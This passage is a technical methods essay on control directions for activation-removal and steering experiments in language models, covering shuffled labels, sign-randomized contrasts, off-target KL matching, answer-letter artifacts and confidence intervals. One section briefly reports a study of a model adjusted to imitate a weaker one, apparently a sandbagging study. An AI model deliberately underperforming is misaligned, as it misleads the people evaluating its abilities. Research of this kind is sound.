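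The researchers' method of choosing heads may also have made the impairments easy to disrupt. They re-enabled heads until restoring any one of the heads still disabled would lower the classifier's probability to 0.5 or below. Each impairment therefore depended on every disabled head, so it is less surprising that a small change elsewhere could disrupt it. A benchmark score averaged over many questions should usually be less fragile, but answers to questions on which the model is nearly undecided between two options could be just as easy to disrupt.

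Giving a random direction a fitted strength can also make it effective. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, add a direction d to the activation with a strength that depends on the activation itself:

h' = h + (c·[h, 1])d

Here [h, 1] is the activation with a 1 appended, and c is a learned vector of the same length. They fit a separate c at each layer by training the model to produce desired responses to 10 prompts. With this method, random directions could steer the model on several of their 11 tasks, but generally less well than directions from probes. In Llama-3.1-8B, the c vectors contain about 131,000 fitted numbers across the 32 layers. These numbers determine when and how strongly to intervene, so some of the steering can come from them rather than from the direction.

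Ordinary removal has much less freedom in its strength. It subtracts a fraction of the component h·r, and that fraction is normally at most 1, so removing a random direction deletes at most its small component. But if researchers search over layers, ranks and strengths only for the learned direction, part of its excess drop over the controls may come from the search. The controls need the same search on the same fitting tasks, or at least a test at every setting they considered for the learned direction.

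## Control directions built from the data

Removing an energy-matched random direction deletes as much of the activation as removing the learned one, but the random direction may not capture any of the variation the model needs to answer questions. A learned direction might capture that variation no matter which labels researchers used to find it. They can test for this by building controls from the same activations, changing only part of the procedure that produced the learned direction.

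| Control | What it keeps | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Top principal components | The directions along which activations vary most | Any use of the labels |
| Directions refitted on shuffled labels | The activations, the fitting method and the class sizes | Every link between activations and labels |
| Sign-randomized contrasts | The difference within each pair of prompts, apart from its sign | The consistent sign across pairs |
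| Other features of a learned dictionary | Directions that help to rebuild real activations | The link to the chosen property |

### Top principal components

Principal components are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. The first k components capture at least as much variance as any other subspace of rank k, so removing them is a severe control.

Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *H-Probes*, used a ladder of such controls. They asked a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model for the shortest path between nodes of a small binary tree, and trained probes to predict the nodes' depths and the distances between them. The probes spanned six dimensions at layer 31. On questions the model had answered correctly, the researchers compared removing this subspace with four other removals, from mildest to most severe:

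1. a random six-dimensional subspace
2. the first six principal components of activations across the model's written reasoning
3. the first six principal components at the tokens that name tree nodes
4. the entire activation

Removing the learned subspace lowered accuracy about as much as removing the reasoning components, and somewhat less than removing the node-token components. Training the probes on labels therefore didn't identify a subspace more important to the task than the directions of largest variation at those tokens. The learned subspace may still be important, because the principal components may contain the same structure. Dawes and colleagues reduced the node activations to ten principal components before training the probes. If the node-token control used the same ten components, both six-dimensional subspaces lie within the same ten-dimensional space and must share at least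 two dimensions.

On two other benchmarks, the reported comparison is mainly with random subspaces. On GSM8K questions that the reasoning model had answered correctly, removing the distance subspace lowered accuracy by 5.49 points (20 questions), and removing a random subspace lowered it by 2.75 points (10 questions). For a chat model of the same size, the drops were 33.77 and 6.23 points, respectively.

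However, scoring only the questions that the model originally answered correctly can mislead. On 82 questions about common ancestors in trees, the reasoning model kept 17 of its 33 correct answers after the learned removal and 24 after the random one. But the learned removal also corrected 16 of the 49 wrong answers, so accuracy was 40.2 percent both before and after. Dawes and colleagues call the results outside the tree task exploratory and acknowledge having no held-out procedure for choosing layers.

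### Shuffled labels

Researchers build a shuffled-label control by reassigning the labels at random, refitting the direction with the original procedure, and removing the refitted direction. In the invented study, they would label 50 random questions in each of tasks B to E "confident", average the four differences of means, and repeat this many times.

The fitting method affects what the control deletes. A difference of means between two random groups follows the covariance of the activations, much like the mixtures that Lee and Heimersheim used. A regression multiplies that difference by Σ⁻¹, which favors directions with little variance. Suppose a stream has many independent coordinates, half with variance 4 and half with variance 1. The average energy is 2.5 for an isotropic direction, about 3.4 for a shuffled difference of means, and about 1.6 for a shuffled regression without regularization,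 so the regression control would delete less than an isotropic one.

Zhao fitted directions by regression and found that removing one fitted on permuted scores left the probe's performance largely unchanged. *A Navigable Manifold of Hypothesized Consciousness-Spectrum States in Language Model Representations* (2026) reports a similar result for text embeddings. Removing the learned direction lowered a regression's R² (the share of score variance it explained) by 0.11 to 0.15, while removing directions learned from permuted labels left it almost unchanged. Both outcomes, like Henry's, are measures of the activations, so they show that the labels mattered for finding the direction but not that a model uses it.

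*Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) added directions and measured the effect on the model's own output. A direction fitted on yes/no judgments of correctness changed the model's preference for "correct" by 2.39 logits (the scores that the model converts into probabilities) per unit of strength. The change was 1.30 logits when the options were A and B, and 0.46 when their order was reversed. Directions fitted on shuffled labels changed the preference by at most 0.005. If these figures are averages of signed effects, they may understate the effects of individual shuffled directions, because a shuffled direction is as likely to point one way as the other and the effects largely cancel. Removal avoids this problem because removing v and removing −v are the same operation.

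Shuffling the labels also breaks their links to unintended properties. If confident answers came mostly from short questions, the real labels would carry information about question length and the shuffled ones would not. Beating this control therefore shows that the direction carries something associated with the labels, but not necessarily the intended property.

### Other features of a dictionary

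When the direction under study is a feature learned by a sparse autoencoder, the autoencoder's other features can serve as controls.

In *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) used this control to study how models leak personal information. They fine-tuned three models on synthetic medical notes containing invented names, patient numbers, phone numbers and email addresses. For each type of information and each of three layers, they chose the feature whose suppression most lowered the log-probability of the correct text. They subtracted twice the feature's contribution, which reverses it instead of removing it.

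In four of the 36 combinations, all involving names, they then replaced the feature's direction with each of 20 others from the same dictionary, keeping the token positions and the size of the change the same. More negative numbers below mean stronger suppression. The last column gives accuracy on 200 MMLU questions before and after suppressing the chosen feature.

| Model and layer | Chosen feature | Isotropic average | Dictionary average | Dictionary directions stronger than chosen | MMLU accuracy |
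|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 16 | −1.06 | −0.001 | −0.007 | 0 of 20 | 61.0 → 61.5 |
| Llama, 8 | −4.57 | −1.97 | −6.60 | 14 of 20 | Not reported |
| Qwen, 18 | −1.38 | −0.88 | −1.04 | 2 of 20 | 71.5 → 48.5 |
| Gemma, 20 | −2.80 | −7.52 | −9.10 | 20 of 20 | 67.5 → 45.0 |

At layer 8 of Llama, the chosen feature had more than twice the effect of isotropic directions, but most other dictionary directions had an even larger effect. Only the feature at layer 16 clearly stood out from both kinds of control, and suppressing it did not lower MMLU accuracy.

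This design and subtracting a random direction scaled to match the learned component both test the effect of a displacement of a given size. A borrowed direction may belong to a feature that is inactive at those tokens, and subtracting it would then produce unusual activations. A closer control for a removal study would remove the actual contribution of another feature that is about as active on the same tokens.

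### Matching by off-target KL

Two vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) therefore matched the controls in *STEERCHECK* on off-target KL, which measures how far an intervention shifts next-token probabilities on unrelated text. They added vectors instead of removing directions, but much of their reasoning also applies to removal.

For a small addition cv, where v has length one,

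off-target KL ≈ ½c² vᵀFv

Here F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the model's next-token probabilities are to changes in each direction. Suppose vᵀFv is 4 for one direction and 0.04 for another. Adding each with c = 0.2 gives a KL of 0.08 for the first and 0.0008 for the second, so additions of the same length can differ a hundredfold in KL. To give both a KL of 0.1, c would have to be about 0.22 for the first and 2.2 for the second.

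When the KL is fixed, the approximate change in a behavior score is

change ≈ √(2 × KL) × (v·g) / √(vᵀFv)

where g is the gradient of the score with respect to the activation. The remaining difference between two directions is how well each lines up with the behavior, relative to how much it disturbs the output in general. That is the comparison a test of specificity needs.

Removing a direction v at strength s changes an activation h by −s(h·v)v, so the off-target KL is about half the average of s²(h·v)² vᵀFv. This depends on both the energy along v, the average of (h·v)², and the model's sensitivity to v, vᵀFv, so a control matched only on energy can still have a different KL. Full removal has no length c to adjust, but researchers can lower s. If full removal gives a KL of 0.04 for the learned direction and 0.01 for a control, removing half the learned component lowers its KL to about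 0.01. However, half the difference between the class means then remains, so a small effect would be weak evidence about whether the model uses the direction. Where possible, it is better to use controls whose full removal gives a similar KL.

The match also depends on the choice of unrelated text. Removing a direction that is active on exam questions but not on that text can give a low off-target KL and still disrupt question answering in general.

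### SteerCheck's three control families

Luo and colleagues applied this method to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. They averaged the differences in activations within pairs of contrasting prompts and added the resulting direction at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B. On 128 test items, this raised the model's preference for the intended answer by an average of 4.23 logits.

They compared this with 320 draws from each of three families. The first was isotropic, and the second consisted of random directions within the top eight principal components. For the third, they reversed the sign of each pair's difference with probability one half before averaging. They set the strength of every vector to give an off-target KL between 0.09 and 0.11, without looking at its effect on sycophancy.

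| Control family | 95th percentile of effect | Draws exceeding the learned effect | Adjusted p-value | Standard deviation of cosine with learned direction | Draws with cosine of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0.014 | 0% |
| Principal components | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0.338 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomized | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | 0.577 | 25.3% |

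The isotropic directions had an average effect of 1.12 logits, or 26.5 percent of the learned direction's effect. For small interventions, adding a random direction r and adding −r should have opposite effects, so the average over random directions should be near zero. Some of the measured effect therefore seems to come from disturbing the model at this strength, whatever the direction.

The learned direction's average effect passed the test against the first two families but failed against the sign-randomized one, because the researchers had set a threshold of 0.01 in advance. At the more common threshold of 0.05 it would have passed, so the failure is a close one. (An initial run with 100 draws could not have passed at 0.01 after correction for three families, however large the effect.)

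The full test also required a large enough effect on the items that responded worst. The seventh-lowest of the 128 effects was −1.50 logits, and this part of the test failed against all three families. Luo and colleagues had not measured how strong an effect this part could detect, so they treat the failure as a lack of evidence for specificity, not as evidence against it.

### Why sign-randomized directions are hard to beat

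Suppose each pair's difference has length 5, with a component of 3 along a shared direction u and a component of 4 in a perpendicular direction that varies from pair to pair. With 100 pairs, the learned average has a component of 3 along u and a perpendicular component of about 4/√100 = 0.4, so it points almost exactly along u.

Randomizing the signs reduces the typical component along u to 3/√100 = 0.3, but the perpendicular part is still about 0.4. The total length is about 0.5, and the typical cosine with u is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. With 10,000 pairs both parts shrink tenfold and the cosine stays the same. Luo and colleagues give the general approximation

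standard deviation of cosine ≈ A = rms(dᵢ·u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

where dᵢ is the difference within pair i, u is the learned direction and rms is the root mean square. For their direction, A was 0.606 and the measured value was 0.577. Across three sets of pairs and seven layers each, simulations gave values from 0.44 to 0.92.

Pairing contributes to this overlap with the learned direction because subtracting two versions of the same prompt cancels much of their shared content, so the property makes up more of the difference. Shuffling labels across unpaired questions leaves their content in the difference, so the resulting directions usually overlap less with the learned one.

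Controls that overlap more with the learned direction are more effective. Among all 960 controls, those with a cosine near 0.3 had 73 percent of the learned direction's effect on average, and those near 0.9 had 97 percent. The four sign-randomized directions that beat the learned one were close variants of it, with cosines from 0.80 to 0.93, so their success is poor evidence that unrelated directions work as well.

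Luo and colleagues argue that the overlap does not by itself invalidate the test. The p-value rests on the assumption that, if the labels had no bearing on the effect, either sign would be equally likely for each pair. Under that assumption the learned direction is one more draw, so its rank among the draws is meaningful whatever its cosine similarity to them. But the overlap does limit what the test can distinguish. This seems right, so failing the test is weak evidence against the learned direction.

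The overlap is a greater problem for removal because the sign of the cosine no longer matters. While 25 percent of draws have cosines above 0.5, about half have cosines either above 0.5 or below −0.5. The average squared cosine is about 0.33, so removing these controls would also delete a substantial part of the learned direction and understate its excess drop. Researchers could first project v out of each control, as in energy matching, but the learned direction would then no longer be comparable to a random draw, and the p-value would no longer be justified. Reporting both versions, along with the cosines, would be reasonable.

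### Positive controls and new data

A positive control is a case where the effect should exist. If a test fails there too, its failure elsewhere is weak evidence that the effect is absent. Luo and colleagues ran the full test on a direction for continuing English text in French, using 512 items and 999 controls per family, with the random signs balanced within blocks. The direction passed in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A direction for detoxifying text, which they expected to do less well, passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. None of the three passes held up in a sensitivity analysis that allowed a small departure from the assumption about signs.

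They also made artificial directions with known cosines to the gradient of the sycophancy score. A comparison with all three families, using 100 draws from each and the 95th percentile as the threshold, detected a cosine of 0.20 but not 0.15. The learned direction's cosine with the gradient was 0.154, close to this comparison's detection limit. A comparison with isotropic controls alone would have detected a cosine between 0.05 and 0.07, even at the main test's stricter threshold.

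Luo and colleagues then repeated the experiment on claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, using 512 items to build directions and 1,024 to test them. The answer margin moved as intended in Qwen but not in DeepSeek or Gemma-3-27B, and accuracy did not improve reliably in any of them. Even in Qwen, about 18 percent of the sign-randomized directions did at least as well on the margin. Because FEVER had its own items for building directions, the experiment appears to test whether the method works again on new data, which is less demanding than testing an old direction on a new task.

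A later experiment applied the directions from the FEVER study, unchanged, to 64 facts from another dataset, OpenBookQA. For each fact, the user was wrong in one prompt and right in another. The directions raised the score for correcting a mistaken user in all four combinations of two models and two scoring methods. In three of them, the score also fell when the user was right, which suggests that the directions made the models more inclined to disagree in general.

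### The capitulation study

Aamir and Bin Adil used shuffled labels to decide whether a direction was good enough to test. The direction had to predict whether the model would give up a correct answer on held-out questions, with an AUROC of at least 0.70. That AUROC also had to exceed the mean of 20 shuffled-label results by two standard deviations. They shuffled the outcomes within each question to match how they had fitted the direction.

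Three of the eight models passed: Qwen2.5-7B (0.778), Qwen2.5-14B (0.720) and Llama-3.1-8B (0.710). Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.632, above its shuffled-label threshold of 0.580 but below 0.70. These scores come from each model's best layer, and the gate does not appear to correct for searching over layers. The researchers did correct for their search over attention heads, by recording the highest score across all heads in each shuffle.

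Beating the shuffled labels also did not show what the direction had captured. Aamir and Bin Adil used four types of objection, with only one episode of each type per question, so any capitulation and refusal they compared on the same question followed different types of objection. In Qwen2.5-7B, 57 percent of the attention heads in the first layer exceeded their shuffled thresholds, although these heads act too early to encode whether the model will capitulate. Some were presumably detecting the wording of the objection. The researchers then fitted separate directions within each type, and all 46 cosines between these directions were positive, which makes it unlikely that the main direction reflects wording alone.

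A direction fitted to separate episodes with an objection from those without one served as a positive control, and it reached an AUROC of 1.000 in all eight models. This shows that the pipeline can find a direction. But the presence of an objection is much easier to detect than an approaching capitulation, so the result doesn't show that the procedure would find a weak direction from the 17 to 84 questions available per model.

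They then removed the direction in three models and measured how often each model reversed a correct answer on held-out questions. The standard errors below are calculated from the widths of the intervals.

| Model | Gate | Reversals before removal | Change in points (95% interval) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Passed | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Failed | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) | 2.0 |
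| Llama-3.1-8B | Passed narrowly | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) | 1.7 |

Aamir and Bin Adil treat the failed direction as a negative control. They conclude that removing it did nothing, because its interval includes zero, and that the effect in Qwen2.5-7B must therefore be specific. That claim requires comparing the two effects with each other, but they compare each only with zero. The difference is −4.8 − (−2.1) = −2.7 points, with a standard error of √(1.8² + 2.0²) = 2.7 if the two estimates are independent. The effects differ by only about one standard error, and the 95 percent interval for the difference is roughly −8 to +3 points. A drop of 3.6 points in both models would be within one standard error of each estimate.

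The contrast with Llama is stronger, at 6.2 points with a standard error of 2.5, which is some evidence that the two removals had different effects. But the models come from different families, so the quality of the directions may not explain the difference. About 13 percent of the Llama responses degenerated into repetition, with or without removal.

Unlike Jalal-Kamali's, the study doesn't report removing random directions from any model, so we can't calculate an excess drop from it. We also can't infer from a failed direction in a smaller model what removing an arbitrary direction would do in Qwen2.5-7B. The study would need to remove random or shuffled-label directions from Qwen2.5-7B, test it on the same questions, and calculate an interval for the difference between the learned and control effects.

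## Whether a changed score means a changed ability

Removing a learned direction may lower accuracy more than removing any control direction does, even when the model still has the skill the task tests. On a four-option benchmark, the model gets a point when its letter matches the answer key, so it can lose points because it starts to favor one letter, stops giving valid answers, or writes worse text in general.

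### A preference for one letter

In *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a small weight adjustment that made Qwen3.5-4B imitate a weaker model. With the adjustment at a high setting, accuracy on four-option questions fell from about 90 percent to 52.6 percent, and most of the new errors were the letter D. They estimated the average change in each letter's logit on half the questions and subtracted it on the other half. Accuracy rose to 73.2 percent, so a constant preference for D explained about half of the loss. When they shuffled the options' contents, the adjusted model still answered D 66.5 percent of the time.

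The model's answers were most likely to change on questions where it was nearly undecided. At a lower setting, the logits of the top two options had differed by an average of 1.07 on questions whose answer changed and 4.99 on the rest.

Removing a direction could have the same effect. Zero removal is especially likely to, because it deletes the differences along v and also shifts every activation by the constant (m·v)v. Later layers may turn this shift into a constant preference for one letter. The mean-preserving form avoids the shift.

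A simple check is to break down accuracy by the correct letter. Suppose each letter is correct for 25 of the 100 questions in task A. Removing the direction lowers accuracy from 62% to 55% because the model gets 11 fewer questions right where the answer is A, B or C, and 4 more right where it is D. A loss of skill alone would not raise accuracy on the D questions, so the model has probably shifted toward answering D.

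### Reassigning the letters

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, tested whether a direction's effect follows an answer letter or the letter's meaning. They used NormBank, a dataset that labels a behavior in a given setting as taboo, normal or expected. For each pair of labels, they fitted a difference-of-means direction just before the answer, on prompts where A meant taboo, B normal and C expected. They then added these fixed directions while four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters answered held-out questions under all six assignments of labels to letters.

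The direction from taboo to expected originally favored C over A. If the prompt now lists A as expected, B as taboo and C as normal, a direction that encodes the meaning should favor A over B, while one that encodes the letters should still favor C over A. The table gives the average changes in log-probability margin, after subtracting the changes produced by random directions of equal length.

| Meaning of A, B, C | Effect on the original letters | Effect on the labels |
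|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

The original assignment can't separate the two explanations. In the other five, the effect on the original letters was always larger than the effect on the labels. But the directions seem to carry some meaning too, because the effect on the labels was higher than it would be if each direction only raised one letter and lowered another by the same amount. In that case, it would average zero over the three assignments that swap two labels and be about −1.5 in the two that move all three. The measured values were 0.92 on average for the swaps and −0.33 and −0.97 for the other two.

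Gao and colleagues also changed the order of the rows and replaced the letters with X, Y, Z or 1, 2, 3, which gave 108 versions of each question. In all four models, the effect depended more on an identifier's place in its sequence than on its row, but it was much weaker with the new identifiers. In Mistral, it fell from 4.68 with the original letters to 0.97 with X, Y, Z and 0.32 with digits.

There were two exceptions. In Qwen, the effect averaged over these versions followed the meaning more than the identifier. The effect also followed the meaning more under all five reassignments on Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of actions labeled bad, ok or good. But Gao and colleagues intervened at earlier layers on that dataset in three of the four models, and on NormBank the effect followed the letters no more than the meaning halfway through the network. The choice of layer may therefore explain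 the second exception as well as the dataset does.

Directions fitted at the end of the scenario, before the options appeared, had almost no effect on the letters (0.004 on a probability scale, compared with 0.218). Fitting there is an easy precaution, but it could miss a property that the model computes only after processing the options.

The problem also occurs with ID codes. *From Target Selection to Condition Reuse* (2026) tested trained interventions on models that choose among offers with such codes. After the researchers reassigned the facts to different IDs, one intervention increased the number of menus on which the model chose the old ID from 6 to 33 of 128, and another increased it from 4 to 20.

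### The same test for a removal

Gao and colleagues added vectors, so their results don't show how often removals have this problem. Their design carries over easily, though:

1. Freeze the learned direction and the controls.
2. Write each held-out question in several option orders, so that the correct answer appears equally often at every letter.
3. Write the questions again with new identifiers, such as 1 to 4.
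4. Check that the intact model can use the new identifiers and scores about as well with them.
5. Recompute the excess drop for each version, running the controls again.
6. Record which option the model chose, as well as whether it was correct.

In the invented study, the results might look like this:

| Version of task A | No removal | Controls removed | Learned direction removed | Excess drop |
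|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62 | 61 | 55 | 6 |
| Options reordered | 62 | 61 | 55 | 6 |
| Identifiers 1 to 4 | 61 | 60 | 59 | 1 |

Most of the excess drop would then depend on the option letters. Reordering the options would reveal this in the recorded choices, because the model would keep answering D as the contents moved between letters. A constant preference for D would be hard to detect from accuracy alone, since it lowers accuracy by about the same amount in any balanced order.

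Researchers can ask a four-option question with its options in all 24 possible orders. A model that always answers D gets 6 right, and one that guesses at random gets 6 on average. A model that always picks the same wrong answer, whatever its letter, gets none. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) used this test after suppressing features, and took 6 as the most that a model without the knowledge should score. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) applied it to ten questions. The model answered 227 of the 240 versions correctly before training to remove the knowledge. Its accuracy afterwards fell at every answer position, so a preference for one letter is unlikely to explain the loss.

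Random controls cannot replace tests that change the option labels. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) copied one prompt's entire activation into another to transfer the position of the chosen option. This worked in 75.3 percent of pairs when both prompts had the original labels, but in only 7.3 percent when the receiving prompt used digits. Without intervention, the model chose that position 32.0 percent of the time. Intervening on a random subspace gave between 31 and 34 percent with every set of labels, so this control did not reveal that the transfer depended on the labels.

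### Missing answers and damaged text

A model can also lose points by declining to answer. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, studied BBQ, a test of social stereotypes in which one of the three options is "unknown". They projected out a stereotype direction at a strength of 8, which reverses the activation's component along that direction and makes it seven times as large. On 1,500 questions whose text gave the answer, 20.8 percent of responses changed to "unknown", the wrong answer. In the age category, removing a random direction left the rate of stereotyped answers unchanged to three decimal places, so this control did not reveal the side effect.

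It helps to split the score:

accuracy = share of questions answered × accuracy on those answered

If the model answers all 100 questions in task A before removal and 92 after, and its correct answers fall from 62 to 55, its accuracy on the questions it answered falls only from 62 to 59.8 percent. If the eight unanswered questions were of average difficulty, the model would have answered about 5 of them correctly at its original accuracy, so missing answers would account for about 5 of the 7 points lost. Li and colleagues partly corrected for changes in which questions were answered by reweighting the question templates to match the original mix.

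Invalid answers have the same effect, as in the experiment by Kean and Boix-Adsera where accuracy fell to 0 percent with one set of labels. Many evaluations avoid them by comparing the probabilities of the four letters. This always produces an answer, but it can hide that the model would have written something else. Researchers could instead compare the average log-probability of each option's full text. The two methods can disagree. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025), fine-tuning models that others had trained to lose knowledge restored their original accuracy when the researchers scored letters, but not when they scored answer texts.

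More general damage to the text is easiest to notice by reading it. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) gives examples from models writing multiple-choice questions. After steering, some options no longer fitted the question, and some outputs contained meaningless symbols in otherwise coherent text.

### What the model encodes and what it answers

On some benchmarks, even the intact model's score is a poor measure of what its activations contain. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2026) trained linear probes to predict the correct option from the residual stream, and compared the probes' predictions with the model's own answers. These are some of the results, in percent.

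| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B's answers | Probe on Qwen | Llama-3.1-8B's answers | Probe on Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 58.8 | 80.1 | 56.7 | 76.3 |
| BBQ, age | 83.2 | 92.5 | 59.9 | 89.1 |
| MMLU, STEM | 65.2 | 65.4 | 54.7 | 54.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | 90.9 | 90.9 | 85.0 | 85.2 |

When the gap is large, an intervention could change the score by changing how the model selects an answer from information it already has. Park and colleagues raised Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 56.7 to 73.5 percent by adjusting its activations to match the probe's predictions. Removing a direction could similarly raise or lower a score without affecting the knowledge the benchmark is meant to measure.

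The probe's advantage may overstate the knowledge encoded in the model, because the probe is trained on the benchmark's answer key. For example, about half of the correct answers in BBQ are "undetermined", and a probe can learn to choose that option more often. Park and colleagues found that probes trained on one dataset often failed to improve answers on another. Even so, a small drop on MMLU or ARC is easier to interpret than one on TruthfulQA.

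A removal study could train a probe to predict the correct answer on the held-out task from activations at a layer after the intervention, both with and without the removal. If the model's accuracy falls but the probe does as well as before, the model probably still represents the answer but has lost some ability to use it. But training a four-way probe takes many more than 100 questions.

### The chance floor

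A four-option task on which the model scores 30 percent can fall by only 5 points before it reaches guessing, while one at 80 percent can fall by 55. Equal drops in points are therefore not equal losses. The usual correction is

rescaled accuracy = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75

If the model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4, and solving for k gives this formula. It puts tasks with different numbers of options on one scale. For two options, 0.5 replaces both 0.25 and 0.75. But the formula multiplies every drop on a four-option task by 4/3, whatever the starting score, so it doesn't correct for a low one. Comparing losses as a share of what the model could lose requires dividing each drop by the starting accuracy above chance, as in Jiang's relative drop. On task A, the excess drop of 6 points becomes 6/37, or 0.16.

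| Accuracy before removal | Points above chance | Rescaled accuracy | Change in relative drop from one question in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 62% | 37 | 0.49 | 0.03 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.73 | 0.02 |

The relative drop in a rescaled score is noisy when the starting accuracy is close to chance. An accuracy of 30 percent on 100 four-option questions has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. After rescaling, the score is 0.067 and its standard error is 0.061. Dividing by such an uncertain score gives a relative drop that can take almost any value. It is better to set a minimum starting accuracy before the test and to report tasks below it separately.

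Guessing on four-option questions doesn't always score 25 percent. Gan and colleagues show that if a model's answers are unrelated to the correct ones, its expected score lies between the shares of the least and most common letters in the answer key. If D is correct for 35 of 100 questions, always answering D scores 35 percent. A score well below the smallest share means that the model is systematically choosing wrong answers or giving invalid ones. In a removal study, invalid answers are the more likely explanation.

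### Accuracy or the margin

The margin is the log-probability of the correct option minus that of the most probable wrong option. If removing the direction changes their probabilities from 0.60 and 0.30 to 0.50 and 0.40, the margin falls from 0.69 to 0.22, even though the model still picks the correct option. Every question contributes to the average margin, but accuracy changes only when a question's margin crosses zero, so the average margin can reveal much smaller effects.

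The average margin can also change when the model's answers don't. Suppose the margin is 4 on the 62 questions that the model gets right and −2 on the 38 it gets wrong, for an average of 1.72. If removal makes the model less confident and shrinks every margin by a fifth, the average falls to 1.38 but no answer changes. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) requires an intervention on attention heads to change which answer ranks highest, because a shift in log-probability shows only that the intervention affects the model. Luo and colleagues likewise saw the margin change on FEVER without a reliable gain in accuracy.

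Researchers should report both accuracy and the margin, and decide in advance which one tests the hypothesis. The margin needs the same controls and reassigned answer letters as accuracy, because a preference for one letter changes both measures.

### Numerical precision and hooks

Some answers change because of numerical precision alone. Aamir and Bin Adil ran the same model in 32-bit precision and in two 16-bit formats, then compared the labels that a grader gave its responses. The labels matched those from the 32-bit run 88.4 percent of the time for bfloat16 and 89.6 percent for float16. Aamir and Bin Adil had required 95 percent agreement, so they ran the whole study in 32 bits.

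Hardware and batch size can also change a model's outputs. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, with the model always choosing its most probable token. Rounding errors still made the outputs diverge in bfloat16, but much less in 32-bit precision. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) offers a correction that reduces the disagreement between precisions but does not guarantee identical outputs.

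Small numerical differences between runs affect long responses more than single letters, because one changed token can alter everything after it. But if ten of the 100 labels on task A changed at random, with gains and losses equally likely, accuracy would typically move by about 3.2 points (√10), which is half the excess drop. All conditions should therefore use the same precision, hardware and batch size. Running the intervention code at zero strength, as Li and colleagues did, checks that the code itself changes nothing.

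The code that removes a direction is usually a hook, a function that alters activations while the model runs, and it may require different software from the rest of the study. In Aamir and Bin Adil's removal experiment, 13 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's responses were repetitive when generated with hook-based software. With the same weights, faster software without hooks produced under 1 percent repetitive responses. If they had taken the baseline from the faster software, this difference would have looked like an effect of removal.

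They avoided this by generating the responses for both conditions with the hook-based software, and found 94 degenerate responses (13 percent) in each. Equal counts make a spurious difference less likely, but the degenerate responses are still uninformative. If removal had no effect on them, a real effect on the other responses would look 13 percent smaller than it was.

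## Reading a confidence interval on one small benchmark

On task A, accuracy fell from 62 to 55 percent when the researchers removed the learned direction. With another 100 questions of the same kind, the drop might have been 2 points or 12. A confidence interval shows how much of this variation to expect, and with 100 questions it is wide. Many readers compare two intervals in a way that wastes much of the information in the data.

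### What the interval covers

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from an unseen, unlimited population of similar questions, and uses them to estimate the model's accuracy on that population. If researchers drew many such samples and computed a 95 percent interval from each, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true accuracy. That percentage is the method's long-run success rate, not the probability that a particular published interval contains the true accuracy. *A "Significant" Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* lists the second interpretation as a common mistake.

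Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of variation:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Data variance comes from the choice of questions, and prediction variance comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. In the invented study, the model's answer is always the letter with the highest probability, so it answers a given question the same way every time, apart from differences in numerical precision. The interval therefore covers only uncertainty from the choice of questions. Uncertainty from the choice of tasks or control directions must be handled separately.

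Someone who cares only about a fixed list of questions, such as the public driving test questions in Wang's example, can ignore data variance. The 7-point drop on the 100 questions in task A is a fact about those questions. Data variance matters when researchers use the drop to support a claim about the skill that the questions test.

Always taking the most probable letter eliminates prediction variance, but it can increase data variance. In Miller's example, the probability of the correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a set of true/false questions. If each question's score is that probability, the variance between questions is 1/12. If the score is 1 when the probability exceeds one half and 0 otherwise, the variance is 1/4, three times as large. Scoring by probability therefore gives narrower intervals, but like the margin, the score can change even when the model's answers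 stay the same.

### The normal and Wilson formulas

With p̂ as the observed accuracy and n as the number of questions, the usual interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

The square root is the standard error, and it is multiplied by 1.96 because 95 percent of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. For 62 correct answers out of 100, the standard error is √(0.62 × 0.38/100), or 4.9 percentage points, and the interval runs from 52.5 to 71.5 percent.

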